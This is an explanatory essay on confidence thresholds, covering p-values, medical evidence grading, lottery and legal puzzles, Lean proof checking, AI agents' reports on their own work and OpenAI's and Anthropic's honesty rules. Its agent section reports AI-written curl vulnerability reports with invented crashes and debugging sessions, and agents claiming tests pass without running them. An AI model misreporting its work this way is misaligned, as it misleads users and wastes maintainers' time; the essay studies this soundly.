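Benjamin and colleagues want fields that use a significance threshold of 0.05 to lower it to 0.005 for new discoveries, and to call results between the two "suggestive". Their main argument is that this would reduce the share of published discoveries that are false. Suppose psychologists test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. At a threshold of 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 false ones will pass. Even if every true one passes too, a third of the discoveries are false. At 0.005, only about 5 false ones pass, and the share falls to about 5%. Both shares are higher if the studies are too small to detect every real effect.

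They also cite projects that repeated published experiments. In psychology, 50% of the results with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%. The main drawback of the stricter threshold is that a study needs about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) replied that researchers should choose and defend a p-value threshold for each study before they collect data, and stop using the phrase "statistically significant". Someone analysing a large existing dataset can use a strict threshold. Someone experimenting on animals has to consider how many more animals a stricter threshold would require, and might reasonably choose one looser than 0.05. Lakens and colleagues also fear that if every new study needs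 more participants, researchers will have less money to repeat old studies and will rely even more on students and online volunteers.

They also doubt the evidence for the 0.005 threshold. The difference in psychology's replication rates has a p-value of 0.015, so under the proposed rule it is only suggestive. Results just below 0.05 may also replicate poorly because some researchers try one analysis after another until they get a significant result, which a lower threshold wouldn't necessarily stop. And the prior odds of 1 to 10 come from an analysis of only 73 psychology studies.

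The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Benjamin and colleagues accept that the right threshold depends on the prior odds, the number of tests and the relative harm of false positives and false negatives, but they think readers need a consistent benchmark within a field. As with an assistant's thresholds, a strict default with exceptions that researchers justify in advance seems best. Somebody else has to check those justifications, because researchers usually want their results to pass the threshold they choose.

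### How medicine separates evidence from advice

Medical guideline panels have to say how good the evidence for a treatment is and whether doctors should use it. Many use a system called GRADE, which rates the two separately, much as the climate panel separates evidence from likelihood. Panels first rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* defines "high" to mean that the panel is very confident the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" to mean that the true effect is probably substantially different. A panel could therefore be almost sure that a drug lowers blood pressure and still have low certainty about how much.

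In *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), randomised trials start with a high rating and other studies with a low one. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on children's allergies, lists reasons to change the rating. Panels lower it if the studies are biased, imprecise or inconsistent, if they address the question only indirectly, or if researchers may have left unfavourable results unpublished. They can raise the rating of non-randomised studies if, for example, the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

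The panel then makes a strong or a conditional recommendation. In *Core GRADE 7*, Guyatt (2025) explains that a strong recommendation is for treatments whose benefits clearly outweigh their harms, given what patients value and how certain the evidence is. Low certainty normally means a conditional recommendation, but MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* describes five exceptions. One is a life-threatening illness. The World Health Organization strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir for bird flu, although the evidence came from seasonal flu, because bird flu kills so many patients and there was no effective alternative. Another is a possible catastrophe. The US Endocrine Society advised against testosterone for men with prostate cancer because of weak evidence that it helps the cancer spread. Both panels would have had little to regret if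 the evidence had turned out to be wrong.

These exceptions can outnumber the normal cases. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* found that 96 of the 151 strong recommendations in a set of national guidelines were based on low or very low certainty evidence, or on no studies at all. Some of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where strong advice may well be right. But anyone who took "strongly recommended" to mean "well proven" would have been wrong about most of the 151 recommendations.

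### What an assistant should report

An assistant shouldn't turn a p-value directly into a level of confidence. If a single psychology experiment has a p-value of 0.05 and nothing else is known about the hypothesis, the probability that the hypothesis is true is about 23%, according to the table. The assistant can say without hedging that the experiment found an effect, but it should add that the effect may well not be real, and look for attempts to repeat the experiment.

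When an AI assistant reports a genetic finding, it should say how many variants the researchers tested, because a search of a million irrelevant variants will produce about ten p-values below 0.00001 by chance. The same applies to the assistant's own searches. If a company asks it to check 200 measurements for links with sales, about ten will pass the 0.05 threshold by chance even if none is related to sales, so the assistant should say that it tested 200 and use a stricter threshold.

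A user learns more about a surprising physics result from hearing whether another team has confirmed it with separate equipment than from the number of sigmas.

The assistant should say separately how strongly a treatment is recommended and how certain the evidence for it is. It could tell a patient with bird flu that the World Health Organization has strongly recommended oseltamivir, despite weak evidence, because the disease is so dangerous. A patient who heard only that the evidence was weak might refuse the drug.

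## Is a high probability ever not enough?

A ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets has a 99.9999% chance of losing. Suppose that after the draw, but before the result is announced, a friend tells the ticket's owner, "Your ticket lost." The owner would probably assume that the friend had seen the winning number, and feel misled on learning that the friend had only worked out the odds. Yet hardly anyone minds if an assistant says flatly, on the basis of a reference book, that a film came out in 1994, even if the book gets one date in a thousand wrong. People accept the claim about the film although it is a thousand times as likely to be false. Some philosophers conclude that certain claims need a particular kind of evidence, which a high probability can't replace.

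### The knowledge rule

The philosopher Timothy Williamson explains the lottery case with the knowledge norm, the rule that people should assert only what they know. The odds alone don't seem enough for anyone to know that a ticket lost, so under this rule nobody should assert that it did. The rule would also explain why "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any flat claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes similar proposals that people should act only on what they know, and even believe only what they know.

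Many philosophers reject the knowledge norm. Kvanvig, in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, argues that neither the lottery argument nor Williamson's other main argument establishes it. Vollet (2020) lists rival rules that require a claim to be true, the speaker to believe it, or the speaker to have good reason to believe it, and notes that some philosophers let the standard vary with context. Requiring only good reason has the clear advantage of not faulting a speaker for a reasonable mistake. If every reference book gives the wrong year for a film and an assistant repeats it, the assistant has broken the knowledge norm, because nobody can know something false, but it is hard to say what it should have done differently.

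Critics also explain the question "How do you know?" differently. They take it as a request for reasons, and someone who gives good ones rarely hears, "Yes, but do you actually know?" In the lottery case, the ticket's owner already knows the odds, so "Your ticket lost" would be worth saying only if the speaker had learned something more. The owner therefore naturally assumes that the speaker has heard the result of the draw. On this account, the claim is misleading however probable it is, and "Your ticket has almost certainly lost" avoids the problem.

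Error costs explain part of the case too. Suppose a correct "Your ticket lost" saves the owner the trouble of checking, worth 10 cents, while a wrong one makes the owner throw away $1 million. L is then 10 million, so the odds of being right must be better than 10 million to 1, but they are only 999,999 to 1. If all million ticket-holders asked the same assistant and it told each of them that they had lost, it would be wrong only about the winner, the one person for whom the answer really mattered. Costs can't be the whole explanation, though, because the claim sounds just as odd when the prize is a box of chocolates.

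### Buses and gatecrashers

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a similar puzzle about lawsuits. A bus injures someone, and a witness who is right about 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. A civil court, which needs only to find the claim more likely than not, would rely on this witness. Now suppose nobody saw the bus, but the company runs 70% of the buses in town. The probability is the same, yet most people think the company shouldn't have to pay.

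In a related case, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but the organiser sold only 100 tickets. The organiser sues John, one of the spectators. There is a 90% chance that he didn't pay, but it seems unfair to hold him liable just because he was in the crowd.

Enoch and colleagues explain these reactions with a property called sensitivity. Evidence for a claim is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue would still run 70% of the buses. Similarly, the odds in a lottery don't depend on whether a particular ticket has won, but the published result does. Enoch and Spectre's *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019) defends this account against Michael Pardo, who thinks the law should look for safety instead, which roughly means that the court's conclusion couldn't easily have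 been false.

A defender of bare statistics can reply that courts should care about getting verdicts right. If the organiser sued 100 randomly chosen spectators, a court that relied on the statistics would get about 10 verdicts wrong, and one that refused to would get about 90 wrong. Courts need statistics even to interpret witnesses. If Blue ran only 30% of the buses, the witness's testimony would raise the probability to just 50%. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) similarly denies that reasons unrelated to accuracy neatly show that statistics can't be enough for liability. Courts haven't been entirely consistent either. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz* (1980), a yellow truck with a Hertz logo had caused damage, and a Michigan appeals court sided against the rental company, given that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. However, the logo was at least evidence about that particular truck.

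Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value knowledge for its own sake either. Their later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, calls doing so "knowledge-fetishism". They think sensitivity matters to the law because it affects people's incentives. If a court would hold every spectator liable, John has no reason to buy a ticket, because he would lose the lawsuit anyway. Similarly, if 100 accidents had no witnesses, Blue would pay for all of them, though it caused only about 70. Its rivals would pay nothing for the 30 or so they caused, so they would have less reason to drive carefully.

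The 90% may also be too high for the actual defendant. The organiser may have looked for a photograph or an usher's testimony against John and found neither, which would make John more likely than the other spectators to have paid. This doubt doesn't apply if the organiser picked him at random, but real plaintiffs seldom choose defendants that way.

The incentive argument also applies to accusations made by an AI assistant. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that Dr Marsh prescribed an overdose, but only because Marsh writes 95% of the ward's prescriptions. It would accuse Marsh whether Marsh was careful or reckless. The assistant should check the patient's chart before naming anyone, and if it can't, it should say that it doesn't know who wrote the prescription.

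### When is a theorem proved?

Pólya's conjecture, which dates from 1919, shows why mathematicians insist on a proof. The conjecture is that at least half of the whole numbers up to any limit above 1 have an odd number of prime factors, as 12 does (2 × 2 × 3). In 1958, Brian Haselgrove proved that it is false. The smallest limit at which it fails is 906,150,257, so a test of the first 900 million cases would have found no exceptions.

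Those tests would have been good evidence about the next case, but much weaker evidence about every case. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for repeated trials, illustrates the difference. If a process has succeeded n times without a failure, and every success rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the next N trials all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). After 900 million successes, the next one is almost certain, but the chance that the next 900 million all succeed is only about 50%, and the chance of never seeing a failure is zero. Whole numbers aren't random trials, so this formula isn't suitable for judging a conjecture, but it shows why a claim about every case can deserve much less confidence than a claim about the cases tested.

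The Jacobian conjecture, about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, is a more recent example. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, computations had confirmed it in two dimensions for polynomials up to degree 100, but the general conjecture turned out to be false. Several people, including two famous mathematicians, had announced proofs that contained subtle errors. So although an ordinary written proof is the right kind of evidence for "proved", it can still be wrong.

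### What a proof checker certifies

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the program mathematicians most often use for this. Its central part, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, emphasizes that this is different from checking whether the formal statement means what people think it means.

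Mistakes in the statement can be easy to miss. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version, but it accepts the statement as well-formed.

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean checked the central result. Under the conjecture, any smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly. The model constructed a counterexample, an "exotic" sphere that matches the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof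 uses only Lean's standard axioms and leaves no steps unproved. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) compared the formal theorem with the conjecture and found that the theorem was the conjecture's negation.

One of OpenAI's papers argues that there are infinitely many exotic four-spheres, which the formal Lean theorem doesn't cover. The lead paper detects exotic spheres by a different method, which Morrison is now trying to formalize with other people's help (Morrison 2026, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*). An assistant can say flatly that an exotic four-sphere exists and that Lean has checked the proof. If a user asks whether there are infinitely many, it should say that OpenAI has published a proof but that the Lean theorem doesn't include that result.

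People can easily overestimate what a Lean check covers. The Xena Project found that, of 290 earlier OpenAI results with accompanying Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. *The Footprint Moved* describes a review by the website Artificial Wasteland of 26 of its own Lean files. Six different kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

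Lean's own code can also contain mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the proof also got past an old version of a separate checker through an unrelated bug. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean, including one that Claude proved consistent under an engineer's supervision. So even a proof that Lean accepts has a probability slightly below 1 of being correct, though checking it with several up-to-date kernels brings that probability closer to 1.

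### An agent's reports on its own work

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software, constantly make claims about what they have done. Suppose an agent fixes a program and is 97% sure that the tests would pass, but hasn't run them. If it tells the user "The tests pass", the user will think the agent ran them and saw them pass. The agent should be 97% confident that the tests would pass, but 0% confident that it saw them pass.

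| Flat claim | What the user will assume | What the agent can say otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests pass" | The agent ran the tests | "I haven't run the tests, but I expect them to pass" |
| "This input crashes the program" | The agent made it crash | "This code looks as if it could crash" |
| "This is a security vulnerability" | The agent found a realistic way to exploit the fault | "This is a bug, and an attacker might be able to use it" |
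| "This method is new" | The agent searched earlier work | "I don't know of an earlier version, but I haven't searched" |

The agent should usually just run the tests. Suppose running them settles the question but subtracts k points, and a correct report earns 1 point whether the tests pass or fail. Running them then earns 1 − k points, while saying that they pass without running them earns p − (1 − p)L on average. If the agent is confident enough that it would otherwise make the claim, running the tests is better whenever k is less than (1 − p)(1 + L). At 97% confidence with L at 9, this limit is 0.3, so the tests are worth running unless doing so subtracts almost a third of the point that a correct report earns.

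The same calculation suggests that mathematicians will ask for formal proofs more often. According to Hales, formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns how densely spheres can pack together, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Checking the result still took a lot of computing power. A mathematician whom Anthropic asked to examine it ran out of computer memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

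Maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, have received vulnerability reports from people who hadn't tested them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), project leader Daniel Stenberg describes an AI-written report that named a nonexistent function and included a made-up debugging session showing a crash that never happened. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports to discourage bad ones, as daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced.

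By October, the problem had changed. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, even though all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI. Many now came with a reproducer, meaning code or steps that trigger the fault. According to a post on daniel.haxx.se, about 15–16% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, similar to the share before AI-written reports. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from ending the payments and how much from better models.

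A reproducer can still be evidence for the wrong claim. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 reports of vulnerabilities, all with reproducers. Stenberg (2026) records in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 91% of the reports had identified a real bug. Three weren't bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The project had recently raised its requirements for minor vulnerabilities, so it might previously have accepted a few more.

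These errors take up people's time. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days to process. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that curl received so many reports that it decided to make minor ones public from 26 October so that more people could help. A scanner whose vulnerability reports are right 11% of the time should still send them, because the bugs are worth fixing, but it should describe the bugs as possible vulnerabilities.

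Claims of novelty are harder to test, because no search can cover everything. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that its method is new, and a search would find an earlier version 80% of the time if one existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability rises to 83%. If a second, independent search of the same quality also finds nothing, it rises to 96%. A model may also have read the earlier work without being able to tell the user that it had. For example, Kumar's false proof exploited a bug in the separate checker that someone else had reported only days earlier. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report.

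### Is a separate rule necessary?

In most of these cases, the speaker is highly confident of one claim, but the listener hears another. The agent is confident that the tests would pass, but the user hears that they did. Someone who has checked 900 million cases is confident about the next one, but "proved" means that the claim holds in every case. The probability of the claim the listener hears is often too low to meet an ordinary threshold.

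The lottery and the bus are different because the probability really is as high as it seems, so it helps to ask how much the listener learns. Suppose a user knows that an agent's code passes its tests 97% of the time. If the agent says "The tests pass" whether or not they do, the user should still be 97% confident after hearing it. If the agent says so in 98% of the cases where the tests pass and 4% of the cases where they fail, its report is 24.5 times as likely when they pass as when they fail, which raises the user's confidence to about 99.9%. This is the idea behind sensitivity, which a developer can measure by planting faults in some programs and seeing whether the agent's reports change.

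So an assistant doesn't need a special threshold for these claims or a theory of knowledge. It would be right to give the odds for the lottery ticket. But a developer should still require specific evidence for some flat claims, such as a test run for "the tests pass", because other people can check whether the evidence exists much more easily than whether the model was 97% sure. The record of the run should come directly from the computer that ran the tests, since a model that can invent a crash can also invent the debugging session.

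## What do AI developers ask of their models?

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave. Neither company gives a numerical confidence threshold for any kind of claim. OpenAI has separate rules for medical advice, moral questions and the model's own consciousness, among other things, while Anthropic asks Claude to meet much the same standard of honesty whatever the subject.

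### When OpenAI wants a model to show doubt

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to mention uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". A model should consider how unsure it is and how badly a wrong answer could harm the user, from mild embarrassment to serious injury. When more is at stake, it should state its doubts more explicitly.

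This rule comes close to comparing the model's confidence with the user's own threshold. A parent who needs to be 95% sure of a dose would act differently if told the assistant was only 85% sure, so the assistant should say so. Someone idly wondering when a film came out would do nothing differently, so the assistant can just answer "1994". The words "or should" cover a careless parent who would give the dose anyway. But a hedge does little to protect that parent's child, and the rule doesn't specify how serious doubt must be before the assistant withholds the figure altogether. In another rule, OpenAI told models that lacked "sufficient confidence" to look the answer up, hedge or explain that they couldn't give a confident answer, but it didn't define "sufficient".

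OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a flat right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a flat wrong answer. The invented scores used earlier for hedged claims fit this ranking, and with L at 19 they make a hedged answer worthwhile only above 89% confidence. If a hedged right answer instead scores 0.9, a hedged wrong one −0.1 and a flat wrong one −1, the ranking is the same, but the assistant should hedge at any confidence between 10% and 90%. Two developers could therefore both follow OpenAI's ranking and build assistants that behave very differently.

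The ranking can also be wrong in an emergency. In the adrenaline injector example, the penalty was 5.7 points for a hedged wrong answer and 4 for silence. If the child were in such danger that the penalty for silence was 10, even a hedged wrong answer would be better than no answer.

OpenAI's worked examples are more informative than the ranking. In one, a user asks for the MD5 hash of a word, a string of 32 characters that a program computes from the text. The hash of "hello" is widely published online, so a model that remembers it should give it without hedging, and OpenAI counted adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. For "gremlin", OpenAI considered a wrong guess unacceptable even with "I believe" in front of it. Yet on a hard competition maths problem, it counted a wrong answer as only a minor fault if the model admitted that the answer rested on a doubtful assumption. The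 different treatment makes sense, because a student can check the assumption and perhaps repair the solution, while a guessed hash is almost certainly wrong and no part of it is useful.

In another example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pills are for. OpenAI rejected both the hedged claim "It looks like ibuprofen" and a bare refusal. The model should instead ask the user for the name on the label. Answering such a question takes the user a few seconds and could remove most of the doubt, so asking is often better than any option in the ranking.

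### Different rules for different claims

Several of the October 2025 rules applied only to certain kinds of claim or question. OpenAI also gave each rule a level of authority, which determined who could change it. The developers in the table are the businesses and programmers who build products on OpenAI's models.

| Kind of claim or question | What the model should do by default | Who could change this |
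|---|---|---|
| Facts the model is unsure of | Hedge if the doubt would or should affect what the user does | Developers and users, even by implication |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | Give information but not definitive advice, with a short disclaimer | Developers, explicitly |
| Contested moral questions | Describe laws, norms and differing views without taking a side | Developers and users, explicitly |
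| Slavery, genocide and similar abuses | State clearly that they are wrong | Developers and users, subject to OpenAI's stricter rules on hate and extremism |
| The model's opinion of something | Present it as subjective, not as uncertain | Developers and users, even by implication |
| Whether the model is conscious | Make no confident claim either way | Developers and users, even by implication |

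Only some of these rules are about confidence. The rule on medical advice would still apply if a model were 99.9% sure of a diagnosis, because it reserves definitive advice for licensed professionals. The rule on moral questions depends on whether there is a reasonable opposing view, which someone still has to decide. Models should answer without qualification when there isn't one, as in OpenAI's example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

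Under these levels of authority, a novelist could remove a model's hedges just by asking for confident prose, but a doctor using an app couldn't remove its limits on medical advice unless the app's developer had allowed it. This protects patients who falsely say they are doctors. It also means that the same threshold or disclaimer may apply to people who face very different risks.

Developers gave accusations less separate treatment. OpenAI listed wrong medication doses and false, damaging information about a person as examples of the same risk, which it called "execution errors". It proposed the same remedies for both, including avoiding mistakes, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. The last remedy helps a parent deciding on a dose of syrup, but it doesn't help Dr Marsh, who isn't the user and has no say in what the neighbour decides.

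### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

A model can make a claim by accepting a question's premise. If a user asks why the treasurer took the club's money, "Perhaps to pay off a debt" sounds cautious, but it expresses doubt only about the motive and treats the theft as fact. The October 2025 version already had a milder example, in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The model should mention reports of a possible purchase, suggest reasons for it, and add that neither company has confirmed it. OpenAI rejected both an unqualified explanation and an answer that only called the matter speculation.

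OpenAI published a larger revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The company reorganised its rules around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A new subsection explains how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's view of what a user wants. That could help a model tell a novelist's question about a dose from a parent's, but it could also mislead the model if the novelist is asking about their own sick child.

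Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI dropped most of its rules on style. The rules on uncertainty were in the Spec's section on honesty, so this cut didn't necessarily affect them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old in both philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Some of the older examples had the same weakness, such as the one showing that a model shouldn't diagnose a stranger from one sentence.

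### Anthropic's single standard

Anthropic introduced the current form of its constitution in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. The same norm applies whether Claude is describing a film, giving a drug dose or accusing someone of wrongdoing, and Anthropic sets no separate confidence threshold for any of these claims.

The stakes can affect whether Claude should share a claim. Claude should normally volunteer information that a user would want, but other considerations, including harm to other people, can outweigh this. If Claude is 85% sure that Dr Marsh made a mistake, the risk to the doctor's reputation may be a reason not to mention it, but it isn't a reason to pretend to be only 40% sure.

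The honesty norms cover sincere assertions, which are claims that Claude puts forward as true. They don't cover performative ones, such as a villain's lines in a story or a speech for one side of a debate, because the user knows that Claude isn't vouching for them. OpenAI's rules similarly allow made-up statistics in a satirical article. Claude can therefore write "Five millilitres is plenty" as a line of dialogue without knowing whether it's true, but must be very confident of it before giving the same sentence as an answer to a parent.

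Anthropic also warns Claude against deliberate vagueness. Claude may decline to answer, but it should do so openly rather than give a noncommittal reply. Without this rule, an assistant could meet almost any confidence threshold, such as being 95% sure before it makes a claim, by answering "It depends on many factors", which is nearly always true but hardly ever helpful.

Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as rules of action and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier for an outsider to check. If OpenAI forbids a definitive diagnosis, anyone can look through a model's answers for one. A researcher can't check whether Claude has conveyed exactly as much confidence as it has without first measuring that confidence. But a general standard also applies to questions the rule-writers didn't anticipate, which may be why OpenAI now puts more weight on judgement as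 well.

### Three questions compared

The differences are easier to see in the answers that each company wants.

| Question | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Why do I get dizzy when I stand up?" | Explain the usual cause and when to see a doctor, without diagnosing the user | Give frank advice that fits the person's situation, without needless caveats |
| "Should euthanasia be legal?" | Describe the laws and the range of views without taking a stance | Give a balanced account and normally not volunteer an opinion |
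| "Are you conscious?" | Say that the question is open, without a confident yes or no | Approach the question with openness; the evidence doesn't support a confident denial |

OpenAI accepted the statement that dizziness like this user's is typically due to orthostatic hypotension, a sudden fall in blood pressure on standing, but rejected "You have orthostatic hypotension." The first statement is about people in general, and a model could be 99% sure of it. If nine in ten people with this complaint have the condition, the model should be only about 90% sure that this user does. An ordinary threshold of 95% would therefore allow the first statement and forbid the second, with no special rule for medicine. The special rule matters when the user gives enough detail to make a diagnosis nearly certain. OpenAI would still want the model not to give one, while Anthropic's text leans towards having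 the model tell the user what the evidence suggests.

This difference is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI also rejected a reply to a user who asked whether to buy a company's shares. In that reply, the model declined because it wasn't a licensed adviser and added only that the right investment depends on the user's goals, timeline and risk tolerance. OpenAI preferred an answer that mentioned the usual case for index funds and offered to set out the arguments about the company.

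OpenAI and Anthropic both want a balanced answer on euthanasia, but they describe the model's position differently. OpenAI wanted opinions framed as subjective, and accepted "I don't have any opinions on that" in reply to a question about affirmative action. If a user insisted that the model pick a side, the model could flip an imaginary coin and announce the result. Anthropic lets Claude decline to give its view while acknowledging that it has one. It also asks Claude to treat moral questions with the humility suited to open factual ones, and to spread its confidence over several moral views.

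Calling an opinion about anchovy ice cream subjective makes sense, because there is probably nothing to be uncertain about. This is less clearly right for an opinion about euthanasia. If some answers to moral questions are better than others, a model can be 70% confident in one, and saying "That's subjective" would hide that confidence from the user. If no answer is better, saying "I'm 70% sure" would be misleading. Anthropic's wording works for someone who hasn't settled which is true, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether 70% confidence is calibrated.

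### Is trained uncertainty about consciousness sincere?

Some questions about a model are much easier to answer than others. A developer can find out whether a model can open a spreadsheet by giving it one, but there is no agreed test for whether the model is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be that model.

In its October 2025 rules, OpenAI treated "No, I am not conscious" and "Yes, I am conscious" as equally unacceptable. The approved answer was that people have long debated consciousness and that the model was "quite uncertain". OpenAI called this a practical choice. It thought the answer reflected scientific opinion, was safer for people learning about AI, and would be easy for researchers to remove.

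One objection is that the model's uncertainty about whether it is conscious is a performance, since OpenAI chose that answer and trained the model to give it. If OpenAI had preferred a confident denial, the model would presumably have given one. The answer also isn't evidence about consciousness, because a model trained this way would give it whether or not it was conscious. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the model was conscious should still think so after hearing the answer.

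Defenders can reply that training shapes everything a model says, including that Paris is the capital of France, and nobody calls that a performance. A trained "yes" or "no" would be just as artificial as a trained "I don't know", and would go further beyond the evidence. Anthropic similarly writes in its constitution that it could train Claude to confidently deny that Claude's interests matter morally, but doesn't think the evidence justifies that much confidence.

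The reply works for the claim that "researchers disagree about whether AI can be conscious." That claim is true and users can check it, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI chose the words. The comparison with Paris doesn't help with "I'm quite uncertain," which is a claim about the model's own state. Developers can check a model's answers about capitals against an atlas and correct its confidence when it is too high, but they have no answer key for consciousness, so they can't tell whether a model that reports 50%, or 5%, is well calibrated. Anthropic accepts this limit and doesn't count Claude's reports as evidence about whether Claude is conscious, because the training text, including the constitution, influences them.

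A model could avoid most of the difficulty by saying that researchers disagree, and that its own answer is poor evidence because of how its developer trained it. It can say both without hedging. This seems more honest than answering confidently or acting personally puzzled.

OpenAI didn't treat the model's own nature consistently. The flat statement that a model has no opinions is also a claim about its inner workings, and it is hard to establish. In another example, a developer tells a bot that it is a version of GPT-4 called Fred and asks it to deflect questions about this. OpenAI accepted the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred," although the bot's instructions named GPT-4 and the doubt was therefore feigned. Anthropic also lets businesses rename Claude and keep the underlying model secret, but Claude may not deny being Claude. Declining to answer would have kept the model secret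 without teaching users that "I'm not sure" may be untrue.

### How well do models follow the rules?

OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 Spec that its models didn't yet fully follow it. It later released the Model Spec Evals, a set of 596 prompts for measuring how closely they do. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, while GPT-5.4 Thinking, from March 2026, complied 87% of the time. OpenAI found that models that reason before answering did clearly better in earlier generations, but that later GPT-5 models all scored in the mid-to-high 80s.

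These figures measure how well models follow the whole Spec, from privacy to tone, so they are weak evidence about thresholds. A model that scores 87% fails about 77 prompts. If 30 of the prompts tested whether a model expresses doubt properly, it could fail all 30 and still get that score. The prompts also cover only text, not images or tasks that a model carries out as an agent, so they don't test the blurry pill bottle case or whether an agent says "The tests pass" without running them.

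A perfect score on the prompts about uncertainty might not show that a model responds to stakes. A model that hedged every medical answer and no film answer would probably do well, even though it was responding to the subject rather than the consequences. A better test would include two requests for the same dose, one for a scene in a novel and one for a child who is about to take the medicine. The answers should differ only in how much the model hedges the figure.

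Developers also adjust hedging for reasons that have little to do with how much harm an error could do. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" that interrupted the flow of conversation. In its release notes, OpenAI attributed the changes to user feedback and said answers would also be more accurate. Users are good judges of whether a caveat about a film is annoying, but their feedback is less reliable on a caveat about a drug dose, because most of those who ignore it will come to no harm and will remember only the interruption.

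## Do models demand more confidence when errors cost more?

OpenAI asks its models to show more doubt when a wrong answer could do more harm. Researchers have tested a simpler version of this skill by stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt and counting how often the model abstains. As the penalty rises, a model that demands more confidence should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right. In some experiments, models abstained more, though not by the right amount, and in others their behavior hardly changed. The wording of the prompt often mattered more than the size of the penalty. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

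### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model is 5% sure of an answer, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns none, so always guessing gives the best expected score. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found only one that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. That test, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" lower (3 or 4 out of 10) than a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6).

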